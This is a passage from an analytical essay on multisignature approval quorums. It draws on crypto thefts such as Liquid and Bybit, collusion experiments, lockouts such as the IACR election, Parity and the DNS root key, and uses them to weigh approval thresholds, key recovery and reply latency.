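| Bybit, February 2025 | 3 signers | About $1.5 billion | One supplier's approval website | 1 |
| Liquid, September 2026 | 11 of 15 | About $320 million | Faulty software on the signers' machines | 1 |

These cases show which shared items attackers reach. We can't use them to estimate how often quorums succeed, because the quorum failed in every one.

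Ronin served the online game Axie Infinity. According to the account that its developer, Sky Mavis, published six days after the theft, Sky Mavis ran four of the nine signers and the Axie DAO, a separate organisation, ran another. In November 2021 the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf during a surge of new users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, so an attacker who broke into Sky Mavis got all five approvals needed. The permission had reduced the number of organisations an attacker had to compromise from two to one, and the list of signers did not show this.

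Sky Mavis responded by raising the threshold to eight of nine. If one event can deliver g signers, an attacker still needs m − g others. Because one company held four signers, the change raised the number of others needed from one to four. This is the best argument for rules such as SEAL's 7-of-9, which looked far too strict for independent signers. Such rules make sense where one event can reach four or five signers, but not where it can reach all nine. A higher threshold also makes lockout more likely. With the firm's 5% yearly chance of losing each key, an 8-of-9 quorum locks up in about 7% of years.

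Harmony said it had stored the Horizon bridge's keys itself, under two layers of encryption, and that the attacker had decrypted enough of them to sign. It then raised the bridge's threshold to four of five. The higher threshold helps against an intruder who finds only two keys, but someone who breaks into the common store may find them all.

Multichain used a threshold signature. In a statement a week after the losses, its team said that Chinese police had detained the chief executive in May, and that the servers holding the key shares ran under the chief executive's personal cloud account. Whoever controlled that account could reach every share. The team also lost access to the servers, so the arrangement weakened the protection against lockout too.

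The Bybit attacker broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, which supplied the approval website, and altered the page that Bybit's signers used. The page displayed a routine transfer while the signers' devices received a change that gave away control of the wallet, and three people approved it. The attacker did not compromise the signers or their keys, and Safe's program on the blockchain counted the signatures correctly, but all three people had relied on the same page to learn what they were signing. An inventory limited to the signers and their keys would not have included the supplier.

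### Liquid: fifteen signers, one faulty check

Liquid is a separate blockchain linked to Bitcoin, built by Blockstream. Its users hold a token, L-BTC, which they can exchange for bitcoin from a common reserve. Fifteen operators run the machines that sign Liquid's blocks and guard the reserve, and any eleven of them can pay out of it. On 6 September 2026 they paid out 3,996 bitcoin, about 95% of the reserve, for unbacked L-BTC that an attacker had created. TRM Labs' *2026’s Biggest Hack To Date* (2026) ranked it the year's largest crypto theft up to then. The attacker returned 3,400 bitcoin the next day and kept 598.5.

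Liquid hides the amounts in its transactions, so each transaction carries range proofs, which show that no hidden amount is negative. Without them, as Narula (2026) explains in *Liquid hack*, someone could spend 10 coins, create one output of −4,000 and another of 4,010, and abandon the negative one. The totals would balance, but 4,000 new coins would exist.

Because checking a range proof is slow, Elements, the software on Liquid's machines, kept a list of proofs that had already passed and skipped the check for those. CertiK's *Liquid Network Incident Analysis* traces the theft to this list's labels, because two different inputs could produce the same one. According to Bitquery's *Liquid Network hack*, the software joined four values end to end without marking where each one ended, much as "12" followed by "3" looks the same as "1" followed by "23". The attacker planted one proof 68 times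 over 14 hours, apparently to get it onto every machine's list, and then submitted the transaction that created the false coins.

Blockstream said that no keys had been compromised (The Hacker News, *Liquid Hackers Return 3,400 Bitcoin Taken via Elements Bug*, 2026). The signers checked that the bitcoin was going to an approved address and that someone had destroyed the same amount of L-BTC (Sawinyh, *Liquid Network*, 2026). Both were true, but Elements was responsible for checking whether the L-BTC was genuine. A Liquid block becomes final only after eleven signers have validated and signed it, so at least eleven must have used software that accepted the false coins.

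That mostly answers whether the signers approved because they all ran the same faulty program. The fifteen may not all have had the same version, though, and accounts conflict on this. Bitquery says everyone was running a release from April. Gizmodo's *Hackers Drain $320 Million From Bitcoin's Liquid Network* reports that a recent fix for an older flaw introduced the new one. By Gizmodo's account, machines with older versions rejected the transaction and stalled, while those that handled the withdrawal had the new code. Narula also attributes the flaw to an attempted fix.

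The technical details support the second account. Sawinyh describes the older label as a combination of two values, the proof and the hidden amount. The collision that Bitquery describes involves two more values, which were added by the repair that developers merged into the public code on 2 and 3 September. The signers who accepted the block therefore probably had the repair, although Blockstream had not published an explanation of the cause by 9 September. If so, the common cause was an update that reached at least eleven machines within days.

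Narula thinks even 10,000 signers would not have made Liquid meaningfully safer against this attack. In its *Liquid hard fork diagnostic report*, written after a 2021 outage, the Liquid Federation had expected more signers to make the network more resilient. More signers help if they run different software. If five of the fifteen had used a version that rejected the block, only ten would have accepted it, one fewer than needed.

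In general, fewer than m signers should run the same version of a program, which means at most ten in an 11-of-15 quorum. Guarding against a version that crashes requires a stricter limit of n−m machines, which is four for Liquid. The fault behind the 2021 outage stopped six. Meeting both limits would take four versions at Liquid and three in a 3-of-5 quorum. Versions that share most of their code may also share its faults, so separately written programs would be better, but few organisations can afford three. Staggering updates is much cheaper. If only two of the firm's five signers install a new version in its first month, a fault in the update can produce at most two approvals.

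A limit on amounts takes even less work to add. If the signing machines at Liquid had applied one before signing, they would have stopped the withdrawal, since no ordinary withdrawal takes 95% of the reserve. Sawinyh suggests that the machines could pause when a batch of payments exceeds some fraction of the reserve, but thinks this would have saved nothing at Liquid because a single transaction did the damage. That is true only if the pause comes after the payment. SideSwap, the service that passed on the withdrawal, later acknowledged that it should have checked the size, speed and origin of such requests. The firm could likewise cap each payment that an AI agent prepares. The cap would hold even if every signer had been deceived, as long as it didn't run on the program that deceived them.

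Gizmodo quotes Michael Folkson, a Bitcoin developer, who called Liquid's arrangement "effectively single sig" because whoever writes the validation code can move the funds. Operators install updates themselves, so in principle they could refuse a bad one, but Folkson's objection holds if none of them examines the code. Protos' *Adam Back says Liquid BTC is collateralized after dashboard problem* notes that Blockstream, which develops the code, is also one of the fifteen signers. Flaws in shared code may also be getting easier to find. Gizmodo reports one developer's claim that Anthropic's AI model Fable 5 could identify this one from a five-word prompt, though nobody knows whether the attacker used AI.

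An earlier incident at Liquid shows why the count must cover every route to the same assets. Liquid has an emergency wallet that needs only two of three keys and should work only after a long delay. CoinDesk's *Blockstream's Liquid Network Sent $8M in BTC Unsafely, Says Bitcoin Developer* reports that in June 2020, a mismatch between two settings for this delay let the emergency key-holders move about $8 million for roughly an hour. Nobody took the money, but during that hour the threshold for moving it was at most two instead of the usual eleven.

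### Whether a second approver deters corruption

Signers can also fail together by colluding. Companies and governments use the four-eyes principle, which requires two people to approve a decision, partly because they expect a dishonest person to fear the other approver. Laboratory experiments cast doubt on that expectation.

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schickora, 2011) used a standard bribery game, in which a participant playing an official can accept money for a decision that harms others. The official's role was played either by one person or by two people who had to decide together. Pairs made corrupt decisions more often than individuals. The pairs exchanged messages before deciding, and Schickora's analysis found that arguments about profit crowded out arguments about the people harmed.

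In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption*, Weisel and Shalvi (2015) measured lying in pairs of participants. One participant rolled a die in private and reported the number. The second saw the report, rolled another die in private and reported that number. If the two reported numbers matched, each participant received that number in euros, and otherwise neither received anything. Honest pairs would match about 17% of the time, but the pairs reported a match about 82% of the time.

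People who rolled and reported both dice alone claimed a match about 55% of the time. They had the same chance to lie, so having a partner made lying more common. When a lie benefited only the other participant, the rate fell to about 42%, which is half the rate for partners who both gained but still well above what honest play would produce. A second approver with nothing to gain is therefore better than one who shares the profit, but may still help a colleague cheat.

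The participants played for a few euros, and nobody could prove that any particular report was a lie. The firm's signers leave a record of each approval and could lose their jobs or go to prison, so the percentages don't carry over. The direction of the effect does, so a second approver who shares the gains is more likely to collude and less likely to act as a check.

Suppose a dishonest signer approaches colleagues one at a time, and a single refusal exposes the plan. Under a 3-of-5 quorum, the signer needs two accomplices. If each colleague has a 10% chance of agreeing, the plan succeeds 1% of the time. But if two of them are close friends who would each agree half the time, the signer will approach those two, and the chance rises to 25%. If the other two colleagues would each agree only 1% of the time, a 4-of-5 quorum reduces the chance to 0.25%, because the signer must also recruit one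 of them.

The rule for software therefore also applies to interests: no more than m−1 signers should gain from the same wrong action. For a payment, the sales manager who wants the supplier paid and the colleague who shares the sales bonus count as one group. The manager whose budget bears the cost and an auditor whose job is to find improper payments are outside that group. In the experiments, removing the second person's gain reduced lying. Giving that person something to lose should reduce it further, though this is an inference, not an experimental result.

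If only one of the five signers is an outsider, a 3-of-5 quorum lets three insiders approve without that person. Making the outsider's approval compulsory would prevent this but let one person block everything. With a threshold of four and two outsiders among the five signers, every approval needs at least one outsider, and neither outsider can block a decision alone. This suits the firm's changes to permissions, for which 4-of-5 was already a candidate. It works only if the outsiders are also independent of each other, because two accountants from one practice would fail together.

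## Preventing permanent lockout

### An election result that nobody could read

In November 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the main academic conferences on cryptography, locked itself out of its online leadership election. Turner (2025), in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*, reports that voting for three directors and four officers ran from 17 October to 16 November.

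IACR used Helios, a voting website that hides each ballot even from the people who run the election. The voter's browser encrypts the ballot, and Helios posts the encrypted ballot on a public page. Multiplying the encrypted ballots gives an encrypted total, so nobody has to decrypt individual ballots to count the votes. Decrypting the total requires the private keys of the trustees, who in this election were the three members of the election committee.

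All three trustees had to use their keys to compute the result of the vote. Two did, but the third had lost their key. In its notice to members, IACR (2025) called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". It voided the vote and opened a new one from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and voter list. The trustee resigned and IACR named a replacement. It also promised a written procedure for trustees and a new rule that any two of the three keys would be enough.

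If each trustee had the firm's 5% yearly chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 quorum would lock up in about 14% of years and a 2-of-3 quorum in 0.7%. But the new 2-of-3 rule lets two trustees decrypt ballots together, which the old 3-of-3 rule prevented. In the comments on Schneier (2025), *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, a reader proposed 3-of-5, which would withstand two colluding trustees and also two lost keys.

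It would need two more trustees and a more complicated setup. *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever with a specialist in voting systems, describes two ways to do the setup. Either one trusted person creates the shares and hands them out, or the trustees create them jointly in a procedure that can take several rounds and can fail.

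### When requiring everyone is still defensible

heise online's *WTF* remarks that these cryptographers seemed to consider collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. That was less foolish than it looks. The lockout cost them a month and a second vote, and it revealed nobody's ballot.

The encrypted ballots are public, so three dishonest trustees could have copied them, decrypted them one by one on their own computers and learned how each member voted. They would have left no trace, and the members could not have undone the loss of privacy. Fear of getting caught deters little in such a case, so preventing collusion depends mostly on the threshold.

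With the firm's figures, 3-of-3 is better than 2-of-3 when a takeover is more than 115 times as bad as a lockout. Someone could reasonably judge a breach of ballot secrecy to be that much worse than having to vote again. A 3-of-3 quorum would be reckless in a national election, where a rerun is expensive and could change who governs.

Trustees can also reduce both risks without changing the threshold. Lockout is no longer a danger once the ballots are counted, but the keys can still open them, so trustees should destroy the keys after the count. Until then, each trustee can keep a backup. If backups cut each key's yearly chance of loss from 5% to 1%, the yearly chance of lockout for a 3-of-3 quorum would fall from 14% to 3%. However, a thief might find the second copy.

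The firm's payments don't meet these conditions. A lockout costs it about $100,000, and a wrong payment eventually shows up in the accounts.

### Parity: a lockout in which nobody lost a key

When the Parity wallets froze in November 2017, every signer still had their key and could be reached, though people sometimes cite the freeze as an example of lost keys.

Parity Technologies published free software for multisignature wallets on Ethereum. According to an analysis by the law firm Proskauer (2017), every wallet created after 20 July 2017 had its own small program but relied on one large shared program, the library, for essential functions such as moving money. Parity had put the library on the blockchain without initialisation, the step that gives such a program an owner, so anyone could claim it.

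On 6 November a user named devops199 claimed ownership of Parity's wallet library and then triggered its self-destruct function. This blocked 587 wallets holding 513,774 ether, according to Parity's count, quoted in Naked Security's *Bug that deleted $300m could have been fixed months ago* (2017). The ether was worth about $170 million at that week's price. O'Leary (2017) reports that $98 million of the frozen money belonged to Polkadot, a project of Parity's founder. In August a contributor had recommended initialising the library, but Parity saw this as a convenience and left it for a later update.

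The signers could still sign, but the program that acted on their signatures no longer existed. Because every approval depended on that program, a 1-of-5 wallet froze as completely as a 5-of-5 wallet, and no choice of threshold would have helped.

The freeze is easy to confuse with a theft from Parity wallets on 19 July of the same year. Hacking Distributed's *An In-Depth Look at the Parity Multisig Bug* describes how the theft worked. The wallets passed any instruction they did not recognise, including the set-up instruction that names a wallet's owner, to an earlier version of the library. A thief sent that instruction to three wallets already in use, became their owner and withdrew 153,037 ether, worth over $30 million. Volunteers then used the same flaw to empty the remaining vulnerable wallets before the thief could, and promised to return the money.

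In July an outsider moved money without the signers' approval. Parity published a new library on 20 July to repair the flaw, but in November devops199 destroyed that library, and the signers could no longer move their own money.

The ether is still frozen. *Millions of Dollars Worth of Ethereum Got Locked Up. Here's Why* (Shen, 2017) quotes Patrick McCorry, a researcher, as saying that only a hard fork could reactivate the library. A hard fork is a change to a blockchain's rules that its users must adopt together. Ethereum had used one in 2016 to undo a large theft, and users who rejected it split off into a separate blockchain. Developers drafted proposals to release the Parity funds, including EIP-999, but the community never agreed to adopt one.

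Proskauer notes that the owners had no way to link their wallets to another library. If the design had allowed it, each group of signers could have approved a new link and regained access. But attackers can exploit that ability, and the one who robbed Bybit in 2025 did so by tricking its signers into approving this kind of change. A firm should let its signers make such changes but require more approvals for them than for a payment. It should also keep a tested copy of its approval software and its list of signers where a failure of the main system would not affect them.

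### Spare signers and replacement keys

The simplest protection against lost keys is to add signers without raising the threshold. Adding a sixth signer while keeping the threshold at three cuts the firm's lockout risk from 0.12% to 0.009% a year, but raises its takeover risk from 0.008% to 0.015%. Two separate groups of three could then approve conflicting orders. A trained deputy who has no key yet is a safer spare, because an attacker gains nothing by robbing someone without a key.

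A deputy is useful because the signers can replace a lost key as long as m of them remain. In a multisignature, they approve a change that removes the old key from the list and adds a new one. They must remove the old key even if they think it is gone for good, since someone else may find it.

The lockout figures so far assume that nobody replaces a key during the year. If the firm checks all five keys at the end of each month and replaces any that are missing, a lockout requires three losses in the same month for a 3-of-5 quorum, or two for a 4-of-5 quorum. The yearly risk falls from 0.12% to 0.0009% for the 3-of-5 quorum and from 2.3% to 0.22% for the 4-of-5 quorum.

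Replacing lost keys quickly therefore makes a higher threshold worthwhile in more cases. With monthly checks, 4-of-5 is better than 3-of-5 once a takeover does 28 times as much harm as a lockout, instead of 279 times. This assumes that the checks catch lost keys but not secretly copied ones.

Replacing keys also gives an attacker a new way in. Someone who writes in Ana's name, reports a lost key and asks the others to register a new one can become a signer without stealing anything. The other signers should confirm each request in person or by calling a number they already have. They should also replace the first lost key promptly. After a second loss, all three remaining signers must agree to any replacement, and after a third, replacement is impossible.

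### Fresh shares of the same key

Signers who hold shares of one key can replace all the shares without changing the key. In the earlier example, the secret is 7, the height of a line at x = 0, and the shares are the line's heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19. To refresh the shares, the signers add a second line that has height 0 at x = 0. If its slope is 3, they add 3, 6 and 9 and get new shares of 14, 21 and 28. Any two of the new shares are still enough to recover 7.

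A thief who stole the old share 11 last year and steals the new share 21 today would draw a line that starts at 1, which is the wrong secret. A thief must therefore collect m shares between one refresh and the next. In practice, each signer contributes a random line so that nobody knows the sum of the lines.

Refreshing shares mainly protects against theft, but careless refreshing can cause lockout. A signer who misses the refresh has a share that no longer works with the others. If two of the firm's five signers miss it, the 3-of-5 quorum needs all three of the remaining signers. Signers should therefore keep their old shares until everyone has confirmed and tested a new one. They should then destroy the old shares, because any three of them can still recover the key. Refreshing cannot restore access for a group that already has fewer working shares than the threshold.

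### A separate quorum for recovery

Once fewer than m signers remain, only a route that bypasses them can restore access. A well-documented example is the one for the root key of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numeric addresses of computers. Digital signatures protect many DNS answers from forgery, and trust in those signatures starts from the root key. The key is managed by IANA, a team within ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names.

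IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outsiders, called crypto officers, to activate the device that holds the root key. Recovery takes five of another seven people, each of whom has a share of the key that decrypts the backup. The backup itself stays in IANA's secure facilities, so these seven could not use the root key even if they all colluded. However, in ICANN's *DNSSEC and Security Workshop (3 of 3)* (2021), Kim Davies, the head of IANA, put the recovery threshold at four of seven.

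Any firm should set its recovery threshold higher than its ordinary approval threshold. A lockout becomes permanent only if both quorums fail, so the two lockout risks multiply, but an attacker can use either quorum, so the two takeover risks add. The table shows this for the firm's 3-of-5 quorum with different recovery groups, all made up of people outside that quorum whose keys fail independently.

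| Recovery group | Yearly lockout | Yearly takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12% | 0.008% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.0008% | 0.13% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.017% | 0.009% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 0.008% |

A 2-of-3 recovery group almost rules out a lockout but makes a takeover 16 times as likely. A 3-of-3 group cuts the lockout risk to a seventh and raises the takeover risk by only about a tenth. Requiring every member to approve can therefore make sense for a recovery group too, because a lockout of that group does no harm while the main quorum works.

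These figures hold only if one event cannot disable both quorums. Davies doubted that the root key met this condition. IANA stores each backup in the same building as the devices it backs up, so few disasters would destroy every device but spare the backups. Davies wondered whether IANA should store the backups elsewhere or build a third facility, which would give attackers another place to attack.

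The recovery quorum also proved hard to maintain. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who held one of the seven recovery shares, died in April 2021. He had kept its location secret, as the role required, so neither IANA nor his family knew where it was. Davies's team reached his parents through an attorney and guessed that the share was in a bank box in New York, but had to wait months for the courts to settle the estate. His parents then flew to New York, and the bank drilled the box open. The share was inside, still in its sealed bag from 2010.

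IANA did not need the dead holder's share, since the other six were more than enough. It searched for it anyway because issuing new shares would have meant bringing all seven holders together during the pandemic. Davies concluded that in future IANA should either collect emergency contacts for every holder or assume that a dead holder's share is lost and replace it.

### What the root key's operators did in 2020

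The pandemic also tested the main quorum. ICANN normally brings crypto officers from around the world together every three months to activate the key and sign the next quarter's records. *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (Kisteleki, 2020), a mailing-list exchange, includes three options that ICANN listed in March 2020. ICANN could hold the ceremony as planned, hold it on another date with only the US-based officers, or have staff hold it alone.

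ICANN did something close to the last of these. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that four officers sent in the keys to their safe-deposit boxes and staff stood in for them. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) lists the signing of records for three calendar quarters in one ceremony, so nobody had to travel again that year.

Signing ahead is itself a remedy, but someone must guard the finished signatures. A thief could use them only for the records they cover, and IANA's policy limits each signature's validity to 21 days. The firm could do the same before a holiday by approving specific payments in advance, with an expiry date on each.

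Kisteleki asked how staff would use the officers' credentials without the officers. For today's system, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets staff drill open the safe-deposit boxes, on film, if the officers cannot come and the current signatures are about to expire. It also sets the same published PIN on every officer's card, so the PIN adds no protection once someone has the cards.

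An emergency route that works without the signers can also be used against them. Sergey Myasoedov objected in the same exchange that using the root key without the officers present was bad for trust. Davies (2020) replied in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* by pointing to the public broadcasts and outside audits. These make misuse likely to be discovered, but they don't prevent it as a threshold does.

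If every copy of the root key is lost, IANA's procedure is to create and publish a new one. Everyone who checks DNS signatures must then switch to the new key, which takes a lot of work but is possible because they accept IANA's authority to name it. Nobody had that authority over the Parity wallets, but the firm has it over its own approval system, as long as the power to name new keys doesn't rest with one administrator.

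### Rehearsals

A signer may still have a key that no longer works. The crypto officers use their cards at the ceremonies, so they soon discover a faulty card, but the recovery holders only confirm once a year that they still have theirs. Davies said in 2021 that nobody had tested the recovery cards since 2010, and proposed bringing the holders together every five to ten years to test and reissue them.

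Suppose each recovery key has the firm's 5% yearly chance of failing. If nobody checked the keys for eleven years, on average 43% of them would have failed by then, and a 5-of-7 quorum would have a 65% chance of being locked out. If the holders tested their keys every year and replaced the bad ones, the chance of a lockout over the same period would be about 4%.

A good rehearsal uses the real keys and approval system on a harmless action, such as a one-dollar payment from the firm to itself. This would also reveal a fault in the program that counts approvals, which an inventory of keys would miss. The rehearsal takes each signer a few minutes a month, and there is some risk each time someone takes a recovery key out of its safe.

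Equipment also needs testing, and rehearsals and repairs should take place well before the next real deadline. On 11 February 2020, the day before a root key ceremony, maintenance staff were upgrading a lock when a safe failed to open (Kühne, 2020).

### Thresholds that fall after a timelock

Some systems lower the threshold automatically if the signers have been inactive for a long time. Ray and Saraswathi give the example of a company whose chief executive, finance chief and operations chief hold its bitcoin under a 2-of-3 quorum. After a year of inactivity, any one of them could move the funds. After five years, the chairman could do so alone, in case all three keys were lost in a plane crash or fire.

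To find out when this is worthwhile, they extend the formula for the best threshold described earlier. The owner's chance of reaching the threshold now shrinks over time by the factor e^(−λt), and the attacker's by e^(−γt). Here t is the time in years, and λ and γ are the speeds of decline. They divide the future into stages with a threshold for each and minimise the total expected loss. The best threshold for a stage is

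τ = √((b + a(1 − 2R)) ÷ ab)

As before, a and b measure how quickly a higher threshold shuts out the owner and the attacker, respectively. R is the integral of e^(−λt) divided by the integral of e^(−λt) × e^(−γt), both taken over the stage.

If the attacker's chance does not change, γ is zero, R is 1, and the formula gives the same threshold for every stage. So in this model, the owner's gradual loss of access is not a reason to lower the threshold. If the attacker's chance falls over time, R rises from stage to stage and the threshold drops. For example, with a = 1, b = 2.5, declines of 5% a year for the owner and 2% for the attacker, and a threshold change after ten years, the best threshold goes from 72% of the signers to 18%.

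The threshold should rise instead if the attacker's chance grows at all, for example because the signers expose their keys each time they use them. Any growth makes R smaller in each later stage. In Ray and Saraswathi's formula, the best threshold rises from 82% to 100% when the owner's chance falls by 5% a year and the attacker's grows by 2%. This contradicts their statement that the threshold rises only if the attacker's chance grows faster than the owner's declines, and otherwise still falls.

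The result about the owner does not carry over to real keys. The model reduces the owner's chance by the same proportion at every threshold, but losing individual keys affects high thresholds more. If the firm never replaced a key, about 40% would be gone after ten years, and the probability of lockout would be 92% for a 5-of-5 quorum and 9% for 2-of-5.

If a takeover is 10 times as bad as a lockout, 3-of-5 is the best threshold in the first year. After ten years without replacing any keys, the best threshold is 2-of-5 if each key's chance of compromise has stayed at 2%, but 4-of-5 if compromises have also built up at 2% a year. A falling threshold therefore suits keys that are stored unused in safes, while keys in daily use may need a rising one. A firm that replaces its keys promptly doesn't need to change its threshold over time.

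Liquid's emergency keys protect its reserve if too many signers disappear. The keys are meant to work only after a long delay, but under Bitcoin's rules that delay can run separately for each coin from the time it last moved. The signers must therefore keep moving the coins, or the emergency keys could become usable while the signers are still active.

In June 2020, the mismatched settings put the lower threshold into force for about an hour, but no disaster followed. A firm that uses a falling threshold should check the timer during its rehearsals and raise an alarm well before it runs out.

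### Signers who refuse

A quorum can also lock up if a blocking group of n−m+1 signers deliberately withholds approval. If they never relent, the effect is the same as if they had lost their keys.

Suppose an attacker who compromises a signer can also stop that signer from approving. The attacker can then block an m-of-n quorum by compromising n−m+1 signers, which is as likely as taking over an (n−m+1)-of-n quorum. In the earlier table, that chance is 0.008% a year for 3-of-5, 0.38% for 4-of-5 and 9.6% for 5-of-5. The attacker might demand money to cooperate, much as Buchanan and Tullock's last holdout demands most of the gain from a bargain.

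When an election requires every trustee to help decrypt the result, the last one to do so can be the first to learn it, because the others have already published their parts. A trustee who disliked the result could then claim to have lost the key. IACR's account gives no reason to suspect this, but requiring every trustee lets any one of them void an election deliberately as well as by accident.

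Several remedies for lost keys don't work when signers refuse to cooperate. Replacing a signer takes m approvals, so a group large enough to block payments can also block its own removal. Refreshing shares also requires m signers to cooperate. Adding signers in advance helps because it enlarges the group needed to block. A recovery quorum made up of other people also helps.

A threshold that falls over time can let signers who block requests gain control of the money. Ray and Saraswathi suggest that a 4-of-5 quorum might fall to 2-of-5 after some time. Two corrupt signers could then refuse every request until the timer ran out and try to take the money before the three honest signers moved it. To prevent this, the lower threshold must be at least n−m+2, one more than the number of signers needed to block a request. The firm's 4-of-5 quorum for changes to permissions could safely fall to 3-of-5,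 which would let the three honest signers act without giving the two blockers control.

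## Estimating how long a quorum takes to answer

Approval latency is the time from a request to the m-th approval. If all the signers receive the request at once and are able and willing to approve it, the latency equals the reply time of the m-th fastest signer, so the two slowest signers in a 3-of-5 quorum don't affect it.

### The wait for the m-th reply

The firm assumes that a signer takes 30 minutes on average to reply. The simplest model of how reply times vary is the exponential distribution, in which a signer who hasn't replied is equally likely to reply in the next minute, however long they have taken so far. Under this model, 63% of replies arrive within 30 minutes and 14% take more than an hour.

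With five signers considering a request, a reply arrives five times as fast as with one, so the first takes 6 minutes on average. Four signers are then left, and the next reply takes another 7.5 minutes. With three left, it takes 10 more. The third approval therefore arrives after 23.5 minutes on average. For a mean reply time T, the general formula is

Expected wait = T × (1/n + 1/(n−1) + … + 1/(n−m+1))

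| Quorum | Average wait | Requests that take over an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-5 | 6 minutes | Almost none |
| 3-of-5 | 23.5 minutes | 2% |
| 4-of-5 | 38.5 minutes | 14% |
| 5-of-5 | 68.5 minutes | 52% |
| 4-of-7 | 23 minutes | 0.8% |
| 5-of-7 | 33 minutes | 6% |

Raising m adds a term at the end of the sum, where the terms are largest because few people are left to reply. In a group of five, the fourth approval adds 15 minutes and the fifth adds 30. Adding signers without raising m makes every term smaller, so a sixth signer cuts the wait for three approvals to 18.5 minutes. Going from 3-of-5 to 4-of-7 raises m and adds signers, and the wait hardly changes. Absences lengthen the wait even when enough signers remain to approve. A 3-of-5 quorum takes 32.5 minutes with one signer on holiday and 55 with two.

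Some approval workflows pass a request from one signer to the next. Asking three signers in sequence takes 90 minutes on average, almost four times as long as asking all five at once. One signer who never replies also holds up the request indefinitely. Asking three signers at once takes 55 minutes, because the firm must wait for the slowest of them. Asking all five is fastest but can use 25 minutes of staff time on reviews instead of 15.

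The model predicts too many very quick replies, with 15% of all replies arriving in less than the 5 minutes a review takes. If each reply instead takes a fixed 5 minutes plus a random delay averaging 25 minutes, a 3-of-5 quorum takes 24.6 minutes, about the same as before, but a 1-of-5 quorum takes 10 minutes instead of 6. Adding signers cannot bring the wait below the time one review takes.

To weigh these waits against the risks of theft and lockout, the firm needs to know what a minute of delay costs. Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, model the loss from an attack as the damage per minute multiplied by the time until someone stops it. The same multiplication works for ordinary delays. Where a takeover would cost $100 million, raising the threshold from three to four saves the firm about $5,500 a year. If a minute of delay costs $1, the extra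 15 minutes per request cancel out that saving at about 370 requests a year, or one a day. This is another reason to reserve 4-of-5 for changes to permissions, as long as they are less frequent than payments.

### Nights and time zones

How quickly people reply depends on the time of day. Suppose all five signers live in one city and sleep during the same eight hours, while the firm's AI agents prepare requests day and night. A third of the requests arrive at night and wait an average of four hours for the signers to wake. This raises the average wait for a 3-of-5 quorum from 23.5 minutes to about 104, and the share of requests taking more than an hour from 2% to about a third. Most requests are still answered as quickly as before, so the firm should look at its longest waits as well as the average.

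Spreading the signers across time zones shortens the wait if enough of them are always awake. Suppose two signers live in one zone, two in another and one in a third, with the zones eight hours apart. At least three signers are awake at any hour, and a 3-of-5 quorum takes roughly 48 minutes on average. A 4-of-5 quorum takes more than three hours on average, compared with about two if everyone lived in the same city, because only three signers are awake for two-thirds of the day and the fourth approval has to wait until someone wakes up. The threshold should therefore be no higher than the number of signers awake at the hour when the fewest are awake.

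Travel can delay several signers at once. If three of the five signers take the same flight to a conference, a 3-of-5 quorum cannot act until they land.

### What signing groups have measured

Most published reply times come from cryptocurrency organisations, which use quorums to stop thefts in progress. Elem and Talmon studied 52 incidents with verified timing. When a fixed group of key-holders had the power to act, the median time to contain the attack was about 30 minutes. Councils and committees with delegated powers took 60 to 90 minutes, and votes by a whole community took days or weeks. In October 2024 an attack on the lending service Radiant Capital began at 15:46 UTC, and Radiant's council had paused the service on every affected blockchain by 17:40, almost two hours later.

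These figures probably make quorums look faster than they are, because they leave out groups that never managed to act. Of 601 thefts that an emergency mechanism might have limited, only 130 led anyone to use one. The times include noticing the attack and deciding what to do. The fixed groups range from a single key-holder to large quorums, so the medians can't show how much time each extra approval adds.

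ZKsync, a network built on Ethereum, has a security council whose signers hold emergency powers over the network's software. *ZIP-2 — Security Council Response Time Test-Run* describes a December 2024 drill in which at least three of the council's twelve members had to sign a temporary freeze. Eight of nine teams, one of them made up of the four individual members, acknowledged the alert within two minutes, but collecting five signatures took up to 25 minutes. In between, members confirmed their presence in a chat, joined a call and prepared the freeze, and the approval website had trouble displaying signatures. Adding signers would have done little to shorten those steps.

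The council agreed on targets of four replies within 15 minutes, four more within an hour and the last four within nine hours. Under the exponential model, if the fourth reply took 15 minutes on average, the twelfth would take about two hours. The targets therefore give the slowest members much more time than the model predicts, enough for a night's sleep.

Lido, a service for earning interest on ether, ran a similar drill for the committee that can pause its withdrawals. According to *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle*, the members completed the pause just under 25 minutes after the alert. That time is close to a best case, because Lido had announced the drill in advance and every signer was reachable.

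ENS, a naming service on Ethereum, has a council that can cancel a malicious proposal during a two-day timelock, a fixed wait before it takes effect. *Security Council*, a forum post about the council's test in January 2026, reports that four of the eight members signed an empty transaction within two hours and all eight signed in less than two days. These are upper limits, so they don't show exactly how long the last members took. The newly elected council needs five signatures instead of four.

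Real decisions can take much longer than drills. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) reports that actions by the 9-of-12 council of Arbitrum, another network built on Ethereum, take at least 24 hours on average. Most of its members check each proposal with their own software before signing. Under the formula, a 24-hour wait for nine of twelve signers implies an average reply time of about 19 hours. The firm's 30 minutes is plausible for signers who get an urgent alert about a simple decision, but much too short for signers who need to examine code.

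That checking also makes the council hard to deceive. L2BEAT warns that an attacker could invent an emergency to rush the signers into approving a malicious transaction. A firm that sets a reply target should therefore give its signers time to refuse or ask questions. Lewellen, writing for the security company OpenZeppelin, suggests separate targets for different decisions, such as 30 minutes to pause a system after detecting a serious attack and 48 hours to review a software upgrade. Threshold DAO's *Urgent Response and Multisig Signing Procedures*, written for nine members in different time zones, lists reply targets of 12, 24 and 48 hours as still to be decided.

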